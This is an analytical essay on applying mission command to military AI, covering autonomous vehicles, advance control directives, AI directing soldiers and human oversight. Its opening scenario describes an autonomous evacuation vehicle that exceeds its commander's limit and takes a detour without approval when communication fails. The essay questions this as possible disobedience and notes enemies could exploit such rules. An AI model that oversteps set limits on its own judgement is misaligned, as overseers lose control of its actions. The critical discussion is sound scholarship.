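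The console shows the journey time, chance of detection, energy needed and chance of a breakdown for each route. The commander tries some variations, such as changing the speed to see how it affects the risk of detection, and picks the second route. The commander orders the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed and to report immediately if its exposure rises above normal limits. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5 per cent to the expected travel time, the order is to "notify me with a recommendation". The vehicle repeats the mission, the route and the main limits, as a human subordinate would in a backbrief.

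The ground is drier than expected, and the vehicle raises a plume of dust that could give it away. It has the authority to slow down, so it does, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey time. It sends the commander a short message, and the commander agrees.

Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle messages the commander about the detour, warning that it raises the risk of mechanical trouble and noting that the casualty is stable. The message fails to get through. The vehicle sends another, saying that it is in a dead zone and is going ahead immediately to save time. It is partway round when the commander receives the news and replies, "Detour approved". The soldier reaches the field hospital, where the surgeons can already see the vital signs and a log of the journey.

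### Initiative or disobedience

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative. Their commander notes that the vehicle went past its limit but did so for the mission, which was to save a life, stay hidden and avoid delay. A lieutenant who did the same, with her commander out of reach, would have a good defence under the US Army's rules on initiative. Her defence would be stronger because waiting for the radio to recover could easily have taken longer than the 72 seconds by which the detour exceeds the limit. On a one-hour journey, the order allows three extra minutes, and the detour takes a little over four.

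But parts of the order are unclear. People normally make a recommendation to somebody who then decides, so the commander presumably expected to be asked. Yet the order includes no instruction to wait for an answer, or for what to do if none can come. The 5 per cent limit is also unclear. It covers departures from the route, and slowing down for dust isn't a departure, but in the story the dust delay counts against the same limit. If the two delays are added together, the total is 9 or 10 per cent. A lieutenant would use common sense on these points, but for the vehicle somebody must already have settled them in the software, or at least shaped how the software settles them.

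Whether the detour was disobedient therefore depends on what the commander knew. The software relaxed the commander's limits when the link failed. If the commander knew it would do this and sent the vehicle anyway, the detour was within the orders as both sides understood them. If the commander did not know, a designer had overruled the commander months earlier. In the story, the vehicle was certified for such missions, but it is unclear whether anyone had told the commander about this behaviour.

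Hepworth and colleagues call the detour a "failsafe-mode action at a higher level of autonomy". This is an unusual use of the term, since engineers normally call a device fail-safe if it does less when something breaks. With a badly wounded soldier on board, doing less may well be the dangerous choice. But giving a machine more freedom when it loses contact gives the enemy a reason to jam it. An enemy who knew the rule could fell a tree and switch on a jammer to control which way the vehicle goes.

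Now suppose that the detour leads past an enemy drone team, which destroys the vehicle and kills the soldier. The software made the same choice on the same information, so if the choice was right before, it is still right. Suppose also that the commander had learned ten minutes earlier that the enemy was on that side track, and would have said no. The commander's reply reaches the vehicle when it is halfway round the detour, and turning back may be just as dangerous as going on. Approval after the event is weak evidence that the choice was good, because by then refusing is also risky.

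An inquiry would ask whether the limit was sensible, who wrote the rule for dead zones, and whether the commander knew about it. On some of this, the vehicle's log would probably be better evidence than a lieutenant's memory. Armies forgive honest mistakes partly to encourage other officers to use their initiative, but that reason doesn't apply to a machine's mistakes. A machine's mistake also spreads further than a lieutenant's, because every vehicle with the same software will make the same kind of mistake until somebody changes the software.

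The story is also an easy case because the vehicle is unarmed and is trying to save someone. Hepworth and colleagues say their concept covers all military AI, including weapons. Suppose an armed vehicle has orders to destroy a column of trucks inside a marked area. If the trucks leave the area while the radio is dead and the purpose of the mission is clear, the reasoning that justified the detour would also justify pursuing them. An army could avoid this by treating some limits as flexible and others as absolute, but the commander in the story never says which kind the 5 per cent limit is.

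The laws of war permit attacks on legitimate targets but do not require them, so a soldier may hold fire against an enemy whom it would be lawful to kill. In *Programmed to Obey*, the Israeli law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) worry that an autonomous weapon would always use all the force it was authorised to use. They object to this even if the weapon obeys the law better than people do. They regard the freedom to hold back as part of human dignity, and conclude that such weapons need meaningful human control.

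A commander could answer them by setting tighter limits, which would provide whatever restraint the commander can foresee a need for. Those limits would not replace the soldier who sees something at the last moment and decides not to shoot. Human initiative includes doing less than the orders allow, and the evacuation story shows only a machine doing more.

### How much of mission command carries over

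In 2020 Robert Bunker assessed, for the Association of the United States Army, whether armed robots could meet the principles of mission command. Hepworth and colleagues revise his answers in the light of their story and of recent advances in AI:

| Principle | Bunker's answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Unchanged |
| Mission orders | In part | Yes |
| Commander's intent | In part | Yes |
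| Disciplined initiative | In part | Yes, within set bounds |
| Shared understanding | In part | Yes, in the sense of working confidence |
| Mutual trust | No | Unchanged |

The main objection is that a machine can neither trust its commander nor understand a mission as a person does. Proponents accept both points but reply that the machine doesn't need to do either. The commander needs good grounds for relying on the machine, which predictable performance can provide, and the machine needs a working model of the goal and the limits. This is plausible for a bounded job like driving a casualty to hospital. A lieutenant needs to know that her commander will back her before she takes a risk, but a machine has no career to lose, so it may not need to trust its commander.

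The revised answers are still generous. A story can show what good behaviour would look like, but the vehicle in it behaves well because it was written that way. A plain yes is also hard to reconcile with the paper's concession that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, and that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

Soldiers may also credit the machine with qualities it lacks. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant's beacon because a quirk in its software gives extra weight to familiar data. The platoon concludes that the vehicle has bonded with him and starts treating it like a military dog. Their mistake becomes harmful if somebody relies on the vehicle's loyalty.

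Giving the order in plain English creates a separate problem. Freestone (2026), in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, argues that human language evolved among people who were partly cooperating and partly competing, so it was never a precise tool for giving instructions. Armies already use standard phrases to reduce misunderstandings, but misunderstandings still happen. Freestone advises the Australian Army to use language models for low-stakes work such as summarising and translating, and to keep them out of tasks that involve high levels of trust or autonomous decisions; carrying a casualty through enemy fire involves both.

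The 5 per cent clause illustrates Freestone's point. The vehicle's backbrief gives the commander a chance to catch a misreading, but software can repeat a sentence correctly and still apply it in a way the speaker never meant. Hepworth and colleagues agree that the intent must reach the machine in a form it can process, and point to formal languages that might provide one.

### Advance control directives

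The term "meaningful human command" comes from the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt, who used it in a chapter of the same name to mean something closer to a contract (Devitt, 2023).

Devitt starts from the problem of tempo. Some machines, such as those that defend against missiles or cyber-attacks, act too fast for anyone to follow. Others, such as an uncrewed submarine crossing deep ocean at a few knots, do almost nothing for longer than any operator can pay attention. A swarm does too many things at once for anyone to track. A person who watches any of these in real time contributes little, so she wants commanders to make the decisions earlier, when they have time to think.

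Her model is the advance care directive, which patients began to use in the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation at the end of life. The patient decides while still able to, and the document guides doctors and relatives later. In an *advance control directive*, a commander likewise authorises what a machine may do later, when nobody can intervene, and takes responsibility for it now.

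A team prepares the directive. It includes the commander, lawyers, engineers, and specialists in simulation and decision-making. They run the machine through simulated missions, slowing down the fast ones and speeding up the slow ones until people can follow what happens. Devitt suggests nine things for the document to cover, and leaves the details to each country:

- the machine's capabilities, such as its range, speed, sensors and weak points
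- the terrain, weather and other conditions in which it can operate
- the types of mission it may carry out, and their parameters
- the legal and other rules that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for what, including which functions are the manufacturer's responsibility and which are the commander's
- safety procedures
- what to do with a damaged machine, including how to retrieve it
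- the records it must keep for a later review

The commander responsible for preparing the directive signs it and needs to know the machine thoroughly. Devitt suggests that, generally, the higher commander must understand the directive for every autonomous system in the force and accept ultimate responsibility for its use. Senior leaders could work from a summary of the main decision points. The directive governs the machine for a specified period in which people cannot intervene. When contact returns, the machine provides a record of what it did.

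A commander's signature means little if the commander didn't know what it authorised. Devitt takes this from medicine too, where misleading or missing information can undermine a patient's consent. She also wants directives to cover what a machine will not do. For example, someone has to decide before an uncrewed vessel leaves port whether it should help a stranded boat with Australian citizens aboard if that would reveal its position.

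This is quite different from mission command. Devitt expects orders to machines to be more analytical than orders to people, with many more options and authorised responses, so they specify much of how to do a task as well as what to do. At the fallen tree, a vehicle under a directive would need an entry for a blocked route, a dead radio and a delay above the limit. It would have no authority to take the detour unless the team had written that entry, and if they had, the vehicle would follow it and nobody would call that disobedience.

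Devitt raises the main objection herself. There is considerable evidence that advance care directives don't achieve what matters to patients, because a patient's condition changes quickly and the directive seldom fits the situation that arises. She warns that war will be at least as hard to plan for. But she argues that machines, unlike people, can be limited to functions that can be planned for, and that a machine cannot change its mind about the agreement.

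The limits are the more convincing part of this reply. The machine's inability to change its mind doesn't help, because care directives mostly fail when the situation changes, and a machine that cannot depart from an outdated plan will carry it out anyway. In a hospital, relatives and doctors can also interpret what the patient wrote, whereas a machine out of contact has nobody to interpret its directive. Directives therefore look most promising for narrow jobs, such as two of Devitt's examples: a torpedo sent to disable a ship and a robot looking for trapped miners.

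Writing directives would suit a different kind of officer. Devitt describes someone who takes time, enjoys detail, reasons well about probabilities and can endure many hours of simulation, but no longer needs courage in the face of danger. She leaves open whether the same person would also command in the battle. If not, the officer there would be working beside machines whose limits someone else had chosen. The idea is still a proposal, and Australia, her case study, has not committed to it.

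### Synthesized Command and Control

In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, May 2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University propose building the commander's intent into the software so that human choices shape every step. They reject the usual assurance that no machine will use lethal force without human approval, because that approval comes too late. By then, algorithms may have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving the human to choose from the remaining options. Requiring approval at every earlier step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive.

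They describe a machine's behaviour as a spectrum, like the range of notes in a piece of music. The low frequencies are things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent, policy and long-term objectives. The high frequencies are quick reactions to local conditions. Annett and Giordano call this spectrum A(f), where f is the frequency. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission's priorities, the acceptable risk and the conditions. What the machine actually does is S(f). If W works like an ordinary filter, the relation is:

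> S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

The software would preserve the stable objectives while damping or boosting the quick reactions, much as a stereo's treble control leaves the bass unchanged.

For sound, an engineer can measure what every term refers to. Annett and Giordano specify which kinds of military behaviour belong at each end of the spectrum and what the weights should depend on. They don't say how to measure the frequency of a decision, what the weights would be for any mission, or how to test the result. They also use S(f) inconsistently, for the machine's resulting behaviour in the article's text and for supervisory constraints in the diagram's caption. Their group is still working on using fuzzy logic, a form of mathematics in which a statement can be partly true, to represent degrees of authority between human and machine.

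The evacuation vehicle shows how much work remains. Getting the soldier to surgery under cover would be a low frequency, and slowing down for dust a high one. Near the enemy, the software might give the quick reactions a weight of 0.3. But at the fallen tree the vehicle must either take the detour or not, so a fractional weight can't be applied directly to the choice. Designers could use the weights to score the options and pick the best, but that is an ordinary list of priorities and needs no spectrum.

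How fast a behavior changes also doesn't show how important it is. If a child runs in front of the vehicle, braking is about the vehicle's fastest reaction, and no commander would want that damped. For now, the spectrum is a metaphor for the reasonable aim of keeping the purpose fixed while the details adapt.

Annett and Giordano have also changed their minds, or at least their emphasis, about where the human belongs. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), they required immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and engaging targets. They acknowledged the objection that people are slow, but replied that the delay allows better judgement, since only people can weigh proportionality and the risk to bystanders. In *Losing the Loop* (April 2026), they still wanted mandatory human checkpoints at set levels of escalation, along with transparent outputs and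 decision logs. A month later, they argued for building in human preferences instead of halting the process at a crucial point to ask for human input.

The obvious objection to the May version is that it takes human judgement away from the moment of action. They answer that commanders are also responsible for the design, including the constraints and the conditions under which the machine gains or loses freedom. But their earlier *Losing the Loop* warned that when highly autonomous machines act within pre-set constraints, human influence shrinks "at the moment it matters most". The Breaking Defense article doesn't mention the checkpoints that were part of their remedy.

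## Machines that direct people

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect many military teams to reverse Scharre's centaur and resemble the minotaur of Greek myth, which had a bull's head on a man's body. An AI would choose the targets and set the tasks, and people would do the physical work. This is mostly a forecast, made with concern. Sparrow wants a ban on autonomous weapons, and he said in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) that armies will hand more and more targeting decisions to machines unless people unite to stop it.

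### Heads before bodies

Early computing researchers expected chess and mathematics to be the hard part of building an intelligent machine, because people find them hard. Walking into a room and picking up a cup turned out to be harder. Sparrow and Henschke infer from this that machines will be ready for jobs that consist of thinking long before they are ready for jobs that need a body.

They think armies have missed this because their best-known robots fly. A drone has little to bump into and nothing to pick up. On land, somebody has to haul guns into place, load them, build defences and clear buildings, often in mud or snow. At sea, somebody has to load the weapons and service the engines. But software can, or soon will, choose a ship's route, run its air defences and rank targets. An army that automates whatever it can will therefore give machines the directing jobs first.

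Scharre doubts that machines can judge which targets are appropriate. Sparrow and Henschke reply that the setting often makes the judgement easy. In some battles every enemy tank or submarine is a legitimate target, so the machine only has to recognise one.

Faster combat may then make the predicted shift to machine command a moral duty. An AI that identifies threats sooner would prevent some friendly fire and give the enemy less time to shoot. Commanders have a duty not to expose their troops to needless risk, and a country fighting for a just cause also has moral reasons to field the strongest force it can. If machines direct the fighting better, keeping a slower human in charge could be wrong.

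### Warehouses, trucks and gun crews

Sparrow and Henschke's main civilian example is the Amazon warehouse. Software assigns each product a storage location to reduce collection time, so similar goods may be far apart. Workers could not find anything without the handheld device that directs them to each item they must pick up. Long-haul truck drivers increasingly follow routes assigned by an algorithm. Sensors report their speed and driving, and some systems penalise drivers automatically.

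These cases show that people will work under a machine's direction and that companies find it profitable. They are weaker evidence about battle. Amazon's software has a record of where the goods are because it assigned their locations, and nobody is hiding them or feeding it false locations. A military supply depot is much like an Amazon warehouse, and Sparrow and Henschke expect minotaurs there at the very least.

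Their clearest combat case is artillery. Several people must tow, position and load a gun, while software can find, track and rank the targets. The US Army tried something close to this in its Project Convergence exercise in 2020. Software detected possible targets in satellite images and passed them to the batteries in tens of seconds instead of tens of minutes. Breaking Defense reported that a person approved each "computer-generated order" on the way. Gun crews already fire at targets somebody else picks, so a minotaur would change their work less than that of the officer who used to pick the targets.

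Sparrow and Henschke discuss a US Army headset that overlays tactical information on what a soldier sees, for which the army was seeking automatic target detection and a "digital battlefield assistant". They expect soldiers to come to treat such an assistant's advice as orders. Even autonomous weapons need people to refuel, repair and rearm them, and these people could count as the body of a minotaur, a team in which a machine directs humans. In a podcast for the U.S. Army War College, Sparrow imagined the mechanic on a submarine whose computer makes all the combat decisions, and thought the job would be miserable.

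An AI general would be at the top, but they considered this unfeasible in 2023. Software learns to fight wars in simulations, and none represented weapons, units and terrain accurately enough.

They also concede that the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is overstated. An AI squad leader might report to a human officer, in which case the squad would be a minotaur inside a larger centaur. Sparrow compares this to Uber, where an algorithm tells drivers where to go and people run the company.

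### The premises in 2026

The claim about thinking has held up best. AI's progress had already surprised Sparrow by 2023. He said in the podcast that a few years earlier he would have put a machine that writes good philosophy essays 30 years away. AI has since become far better at reasoning, and US Air Force experiments have compared software directly with military planners. In DASH-2, human staff wrote three plans for a set of strikes in about 16 minutes. Software wrote ten in about eight seconds, though Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all of the software's plans would have worked. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the next experiment, DASH-3, the best software took less than a minute and 97 per cent of its plans were viable, compared with about 19 minutes and 48 per cent for people.

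The air force compared its best software with typical human performance, which favors the software, but the gap is large. A viable plan may still be a poor one, and directing a fight also means changing the plan when the enemy responds. Sparrow and Henschke warned that success in the air had made robots look better than they are, and this evidence for machine planners also comes from an air force. Aircraft, fuel and flying times are easier to model than a street full of rubble.

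The claim about bodies is still broadly right, but exceptions are becoming more common. Ground robots already work at the front in Ukraine. Time's *Can AI replace human soldiers?* (2026) describes the Phantom MK-1, a humanoid robot that its makers hope will one day use any weapon a person can. In May 2026 they released a video of a Phantom loading a mortar, the sort of job that Sparrow and Henschke thought would need people. Duncan (2026) noted in *Killer robots are on the horizon* that the robot moved gingerly, and the video doesn't show that it could replace a gun crew under fire.

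However, better robots would not restore centaur command. If machines can do both the physical work and the planning, an army needs fewer people in either role. Sparrow and Henschke add that the software a robot needs to cope with a messy world would probably also make AI a better commander.

The evidence for the duty is mixed. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads US Air Force special operations, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the 2026 war against Iran (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*), but he is one commander judging a tool his own force adopted. The automated Patriot air defence system was involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003, which Scharre cites in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The US Army keeps a person in the loop for C-RAM to prevent such incidents. Friendly fire is therefore a reason to let machines direct people only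 where they tell friend from foe better than humans do, and someone has to establish that for each system.

*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) extends the duty to avoidable harm in general. A commander who chooses a slower or less discriminating human process over a more precise AI "does not preserve moral innocence by abstention". This argument is persuasive if the AI is more precise. But the passage also describes the AI as "less proven", and a commander may reasonably doubt a precision that nobody has tested in battle.

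The duty to save soldiers does not always favour minotaurs either. Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine who co-founded the company that makes the Phantom, told Time there is a "moral imperative" to send robots to war instead of soldiers. If his robots worked, the same duty would be a reason to keep people out of the fight altogether.

### Orders to risk one's life

An AI commander might sacrifice soldiers' lives carelessly. Sparrow and Henschke imagine one that uses soldiers as cannon fodder to clear the way for a more powerful robot. COA-GPT's extra losses in simulated battles showed a mild form of this danger. Better software could fix that problem, but some people would still object to an AI that wasted no lives, because they think a machine should not make decisions about soldiers' lives.

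Sparrow and Henschke give this objection two philosophical forms. Immanuel Kant held that people must treat one another as ends and never merely as tools, and it is hard to see how a machine could show a soldier that respect. Republican political philosophy holds that people are unfree when somebody else has arbitrary power over them. Power is less arbitrary when those who hold it must give reasons that take account of the interests of the people under it, and a machine seems unable to take part in that exchange. In a podcast on the article, Sparrow and Henschke accept that software can print a reason for an order, but Sparrow says that it has no "skin in the game" and does not stand behind its words.

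They then weaken both objections. Soldiers consent to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and human commanders also send them to their deaths, sometimes without being able to justify the decision to them. Command by machines may therefore differ less from human command than it first appears.

That reply leaves out the fact that a platoon leader can ask a captain why the bridge is worth dying for, and the captain knows what is being asked of her. The captain can also refuse to pass on an order that seems pointless. In Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Sparrow says that computers will not feel regret or be able to explain to a grieving relative why a son came home in a body bag. None of this makes the captain's order safer to obey, so it will matter little to someone who judges commanders by how many soldiers they bring home. Sparrow and Henschke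 end at the same impasse, between Kantian intuitions and a morality of consequences, and call the military case for minotaurs "remarkably strong".

They argue that an army that buys autonomous weapons will struggle to reject minotaurs on principle, because it is hard to explain why a machine may choose which enemy to kill but may not send a soldier into danger.

Having machines direct people also creates practical problems. Sparrow asks why anyone would enlist to be "fodder for the machines", and US cadets prefer centaur teams to minotaurs. Sparrow also imagines a resident of an occupied town asking a soldier at a checkpoint why he is there, and the soldier answering that a computer sent him.

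### When advice becomes an order

Defenders of the centaur can reply that a recommendation is not an order. In *Superior Orders*, Walker Munro explains that under Australian law the right to command belongs to a member of the forces who is superior in rank. Software has no rank, so a soldier who ignores its recommendation is not disobeying an order. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard consider whether a robot could ever give a human combatant an order. Whatever the answer, a human commander can order a unit to follow the software's instructions, and a soldier who then ignores the software is disobeying the commander.

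The other reply is that a person may still authorise whatever the machine proposes. Sparrow and Henschke answer that if the person is unlikely to overrule the machine, the team is already a minotaur. They suspect this is true of the C-RAM. But a commander who rarely overrules a good staff officer is still in command. Command depends on whether the person would overrule the machine when it is wrong, which requires being able to recognise its errors.

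A second article on The Cove describes an officer who receives a target from an ally's AI, with a confidence score of 0.94, and has 90 seconds to authorise the strike. The officer did not build the system and cannot fully audit it. Suppose that the score is accurate, so that 94 of every 100 such recommendations are right, and that the officer cannot tell which six are wrong. The officer should then approve them all, unless a wrongful strike is more than about 16 times as bad as a missed target (94 ÷ 6 ≈ 15.7), in which case the officer should refuse them all. Either way, reviewing each target adds nothing, and the officer is carrying out a decision made by the people who fielded the system and set the threshold.

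A recommendation becomes an order in practice when the person receiving it cannot check it in time. There is no fixed time limit at which this happens. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to judge an automated warning of five American missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and correctly reported a malfunction. The officer on The Cove also finds time to consult a lawyer and question the ally's intelligence staff. The article proposes that the lawyer should always ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI", which keeps the recommendation from becoming an order in practice.

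Having more targets also leaves less time to check each one. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the journalist Katrina Manson cautions that AI is not necessarily the reason for this pace. Staffs also work in parallel and choose many targets in advance, so the average does not measure how long anyone had to check a target.

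A machine's output can lead people to act even when it doesn't recommend anything. During the same war, an analyst used AI to prepare a report that falsely said a Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that US forces were preparing to board the ship, with aircraft already in the air, when somebody found the error. Humans may have given every order, and the incident ended well because there was still time to check.

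Scharre later conceded part of the argument about speed. He told 80,000 Hours that over several decades people may come to direct parts of a battle as a coach does from the sidelines, adjusting the guidance but unable to step in. He would still keep humans in control, above all to prevent escalation. An officer can act on an instruction as vague as "defend yourself, but don't start a war", but Scharre is not sure that software can. Sparrow agrees that no country should start a war because a machine advises it.

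People also need the skill to use whatever time they have. Sparrow points to airlines, which train people to consider that their instruments may be wrong and to keep practising the skills they would need then.

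## The case that command works only between humans

Soldiers may reasonably object to taking orders from a machine, and Robert Bunker, a security scholar who taught at the US Army War College, doubts that machines can take orders in the way mission command requires. In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020), he calls mission command "solely meant for human-to-human C2" (command and control). On this view, people can steer robots, set limits on them and switch them off, but these are forms of control rather than command.

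Bunker's argument is partly historical. "No military theorists imagined armed robot systems," he writes, in a passage that the Association of the United States Army (AUSA) quotes in its notice of the paper. This is weak evidence that mission command can't work with robots, because the Prussians who developed it didn't imagine radio either. Bunker mainly argues that mission command relies on people who feel love, fear, camaraderie and hate, and who understand honour and self-sacrifice, as machines do not.

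### Bunker's seven verdicts

Bunker thought armed robots could meet two of the US Army's seven principles of mission command, competence and risk acceptance, but not mutual trust. Bunker's answer for the other four was "yes and no", which Hepworth and colleagues later changed to "yes".

Mladen Viher (2020), who reviewed the paper for the Croatian journal *Strategos*, explains that robots can meet the requirements for competence and risk acceptance because designers can reduce both to calculation. He says robots can share a commander's understanding in a logical sense but not in a moral one. A robot can have an accurate map of the enemy's positions without understanding why it would be wrong to flatten a village to reach them. In his account, robots can also follow intent and orders, and show initiative, as long as the problem is mathematically well defined, but their decisions become much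 worse than a human's as the battlefield gets more complicated.

As an example of such a complication, Viher describes an enemy who provokes fast autonomous weapons into killing civilians. Even if the weapons win every exchange of fire by the criteria programmed into them, the deaths enrage people who had stayed out of the war, and some of them join the enemy.

Bunker also judged machines against seven qualities that begin with C. They passed on competence and communication but failed on character, courage, commitment, compassion and confidence. He concluded that AI cannot lead in the human sense. He still asked for new models of command for people and machines, research on trust and on how to organise mixed units, and exercises to test the results.

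Bunker's verdicts on risk and trust are hard to reconcile because he judges risk acceptance by what the machine does and trust by what it feels. In his view, a robot can accept risk because it can calculate the odds. But a soldier who accepts a risk also stands to lose something. If feelings matter, then by the same standard the robot cannot accept risk either, and if calculation is enough, a robot that kept an accurate record of its commander's reliability might be capable of trust.

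### Why trust fails the test

Trust in a unit has to be mutual, and a captain and a platoon leader build it by training together and seeing how the other behaves when tired or frightened. In Viher's account, Bunker treats trust as an emotion that grows out of such mutual experience, so he thinks software cannot reproduce it. Even after driving beside the platoon for a year, a robot has risked nothing it values and has no opinion of the captain.

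Supporters of meaningful human command therefore settle for the commander's confidence in the machine. That may not be enough, because confidence comes from tests and past performance and is strongest when conditions resemble those of the tests. The captain has never seen the platoon leader deal with a second bridge that nobody mentioned in the orders, but knows what she cares about and can expect a sensible decision. Mission command exists for situations like that. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, makes the related point that asking whether an AI system is reliable works reasonably well when the system classifies objects or summarises reports, but less well when it writes plans or predicts what the enemy will do.

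The need for soldiers' trust also restrains the captain. Soldiers who think their commander is careless with their lives will hesitate, complain or do the minimum, and officers know it. A company of robots would follow a reckless captain as readily as a good one, so this restraint would be missing.

Still, commanders often manage without deep trust. They give orders to replacements who arrived that morning and to allied units they have never met. In these cases they rely on rank, standard training and the unit's reputation, and their confidence is close to what an officer might have in a well-tested machine. Mission command works under these conditions, though less well, so lack of mutual trust is a better argument for giving robots little freedom than for giving them none.

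In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a monograph accepted by the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, US Air Force major Curtis Michael (2020) calls the same seven principles "a wise approach for employing lethal autonomous weapons". He values them because they keep the commander as the final decision-maker and put people and trust at the centre. Michael and Bunker can both be right, despite the apparent contradiction, because Michael is mostly describing how officers should think when they use such weapons, whereas Bunker asks whether the weapon can do a subordinate's part. An officer can weigh the risk of launching an autonomous missile, and explain its purpose to everyone involved, without assuming that the missile understands any of it.

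An army that says its officers "command" robots, rather than "control" them, may come to excuse a robot's mistakes as it excuses a lieutenant's, when it should be looking for a defect.

### Judgement and the silent guns

In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023), Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, then at the University of Leicester, base their objection on reasoning, not emotion. They argue that command decisions depend on abduction, while machine learning relies on induction.

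Induction generalises from past cases. If the enemy has shelled a crossroads every evening for two weeks, it will probably do so tonight. Abduction starts from the evidence and looks for the best explanation. If the guns are silent this evening, the enemy may have run out of shells, be moving the guns, or be trying to lure a convoy through. A commander has to decide which explanation to act on with little evidence, some of which the enemy may have planted. Hunter and Bowen argue that no amount of data or computing power will turn induction into abduction.

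*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells an apocryphal story about the danger of relying on past data. Operators load a computer with data, ask it when they will win in Vietnam and go home for the weekend. On Monday they find a card that reads, "You won in 1965."

Hunter and Bowen also argue that success in games is poor evidence of skill in war. An AI beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights in 2020, but they endorse the doubts of two other scholars, who noted that a simpler threat fooled the AI after it had adapted to complex ones. Hunter and Bowen describe undecidability as the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case. They cite a proof that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* can encode any computation a computer can perform. No program can therefore work out the outcome of every possible position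 in the game, and war is far less orderly than a card game.

The undecidability argument doesn't show that command works only between humans. It rules out a method that always finds the answer, but this limit applies to people as well as machines. A general only needs to make a better decision than the enemy, which doesn't require such a method.

The argument about induction is much weaker now than when Hunter and Bowen made it. They were writing about "narrow AI", and they dismissed general AI as science fiction that no known research programme could produce. By 2026 the leading models are general enough to write software, criticise a supply plan and discuss the silent guns. Given the evidence, such a model can list the possible explanations, identify the most likely one and suggest what a drone should look for to tell them apart. This is abduction in any practical sense, even though the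 model learned from past data. People also learn largely from experience, and nobody concludes that they can only generalise from it. More data and computing power contributed heavily to this progress, so Hunter and Bowen were wrong to say that these could not help.

In the US Air Force's experiments, software produced workable strike plans faster and more often than human staffs did, but this doesn't show that a model would make a good general. Planning strikes against known targets is a different task from seeing through a deception. Wars also provide few examples for a model to learn from, and an enemy will search for whatever the software gets wrong.

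Hunter and Bowen add that command decisions "require judgement, which is something AI technologies cannot do", a passage that Barry and Wilcox quote with approval in the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*. If judgement means choosing well between explanations, this is a claim about performance, and better models can prove it wrong. Judgement could also mean owning a decision and answering for it, which better reasoning does not provide. In that case the objection is close to Bunker's, and Hunter and Bowen's argument about induction adds nothing to it.

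Some judgement also passes to software when the general is human. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that AI-enabled command systems "fundamentally redistribute cognition across a human-machine network" rather than merely speeding up existing work. The general can choose between explanations for the silent guns only if the software reports the silence.

### When headquarters sees everything

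Mission command could also disappear among people before anyone extends it to machines. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, fear that a commander who can see and speak to almost every unit will stop coaching subordinates and start moving units directly, like a chess player. Intermediate headquarters would then have little to do, because the most senior commanders could direct the troops themselves. AI would speed up the work before and after a decision, but they expect the decision itself to move upwards, since a very fast war leaves little time for consultation. Senior leaders may also come to treat the software as an oracle and stop listening to their staffs.

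They compare two rapid advances. In 1940 the German 7th Panzer Division crossed France with considerable freedom, partly because its superiors lacked the technology to direct it in detail. In 2003 the whole chain of command could watch from afar as the US 1st Marine Division drove into Iraq, and the division's commander kept his autonomy only because his superiors chose to let him. This comparison shows only that superiors have more opportunity to interfere, since they can watch a unit without directing it. The Afghan example is stronger because the theatre commander there often held the authority to approve targets, even for operations by squads and platoons. A general may have good reasons to keep that authority when one mistaken strike can turn a province against the force, but doing so still takes the decision away from junior leaders.

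AI could make this worse by removing a limit that has protected junior officers. A general with a hundred video feeds can watch only one or two, but software can watch them all and flag every platoon that leaves its planned route. Headquarters might also be tempted to steer a platoon's robots without going through its lieutenant, because robots follow detailed instructions without resentment. The lieutenant would then be leading soldiers in a fight while someone else moved half her unit.

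Matei and Reed think AI can have the opposite effect. They regard uneven information as central to mission command, with detailed reports going up and short statements of intent coming down. They cite research that found more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. AI could keep each level near that point. A battalion commander who now gets 40 updates about collapsed bridges would receive one message saying that the main supply route is unusable and recommending another. With less to read and fewer reports to write, junior leaders could act sooner on their own. Filtered messages are also short enough to get through when jamming leaves little bandwidth.

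Matei and Reed acknowledge that the same transparency can tempt senior leaders to supervise every tactical decision, and say armies should design and introduce the tools with decentralisation in mind. But in their design, small units see only what they need while higher headquarters can see the battle in full depth, the condition that worries Simonetti and Tripodi. Filtering what small units see also limits their initiative directly. If the software had filtered out the tanks near a railway bridge two kilometres away as irrelevant to the platoon leader, she would have stayed at the mill and the convoy would have been in danger.

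Their evidence is about speed. In a simulation run by students at the US Military Academy, AI aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it by 30 per cent, from 11.0 to 7.7 minutes. The measures they propose for future use include how much data arrives, how fast software processes it, how fast decisions follow and how often commanders adopt the software's recommendations. None of these would show whether subordinates were using more initiative. A high adoption rate could even mean that they had stopped thinking for themselves. A better test would count how often junior leaders changed a plan without asking and how often their superiors overruled them.

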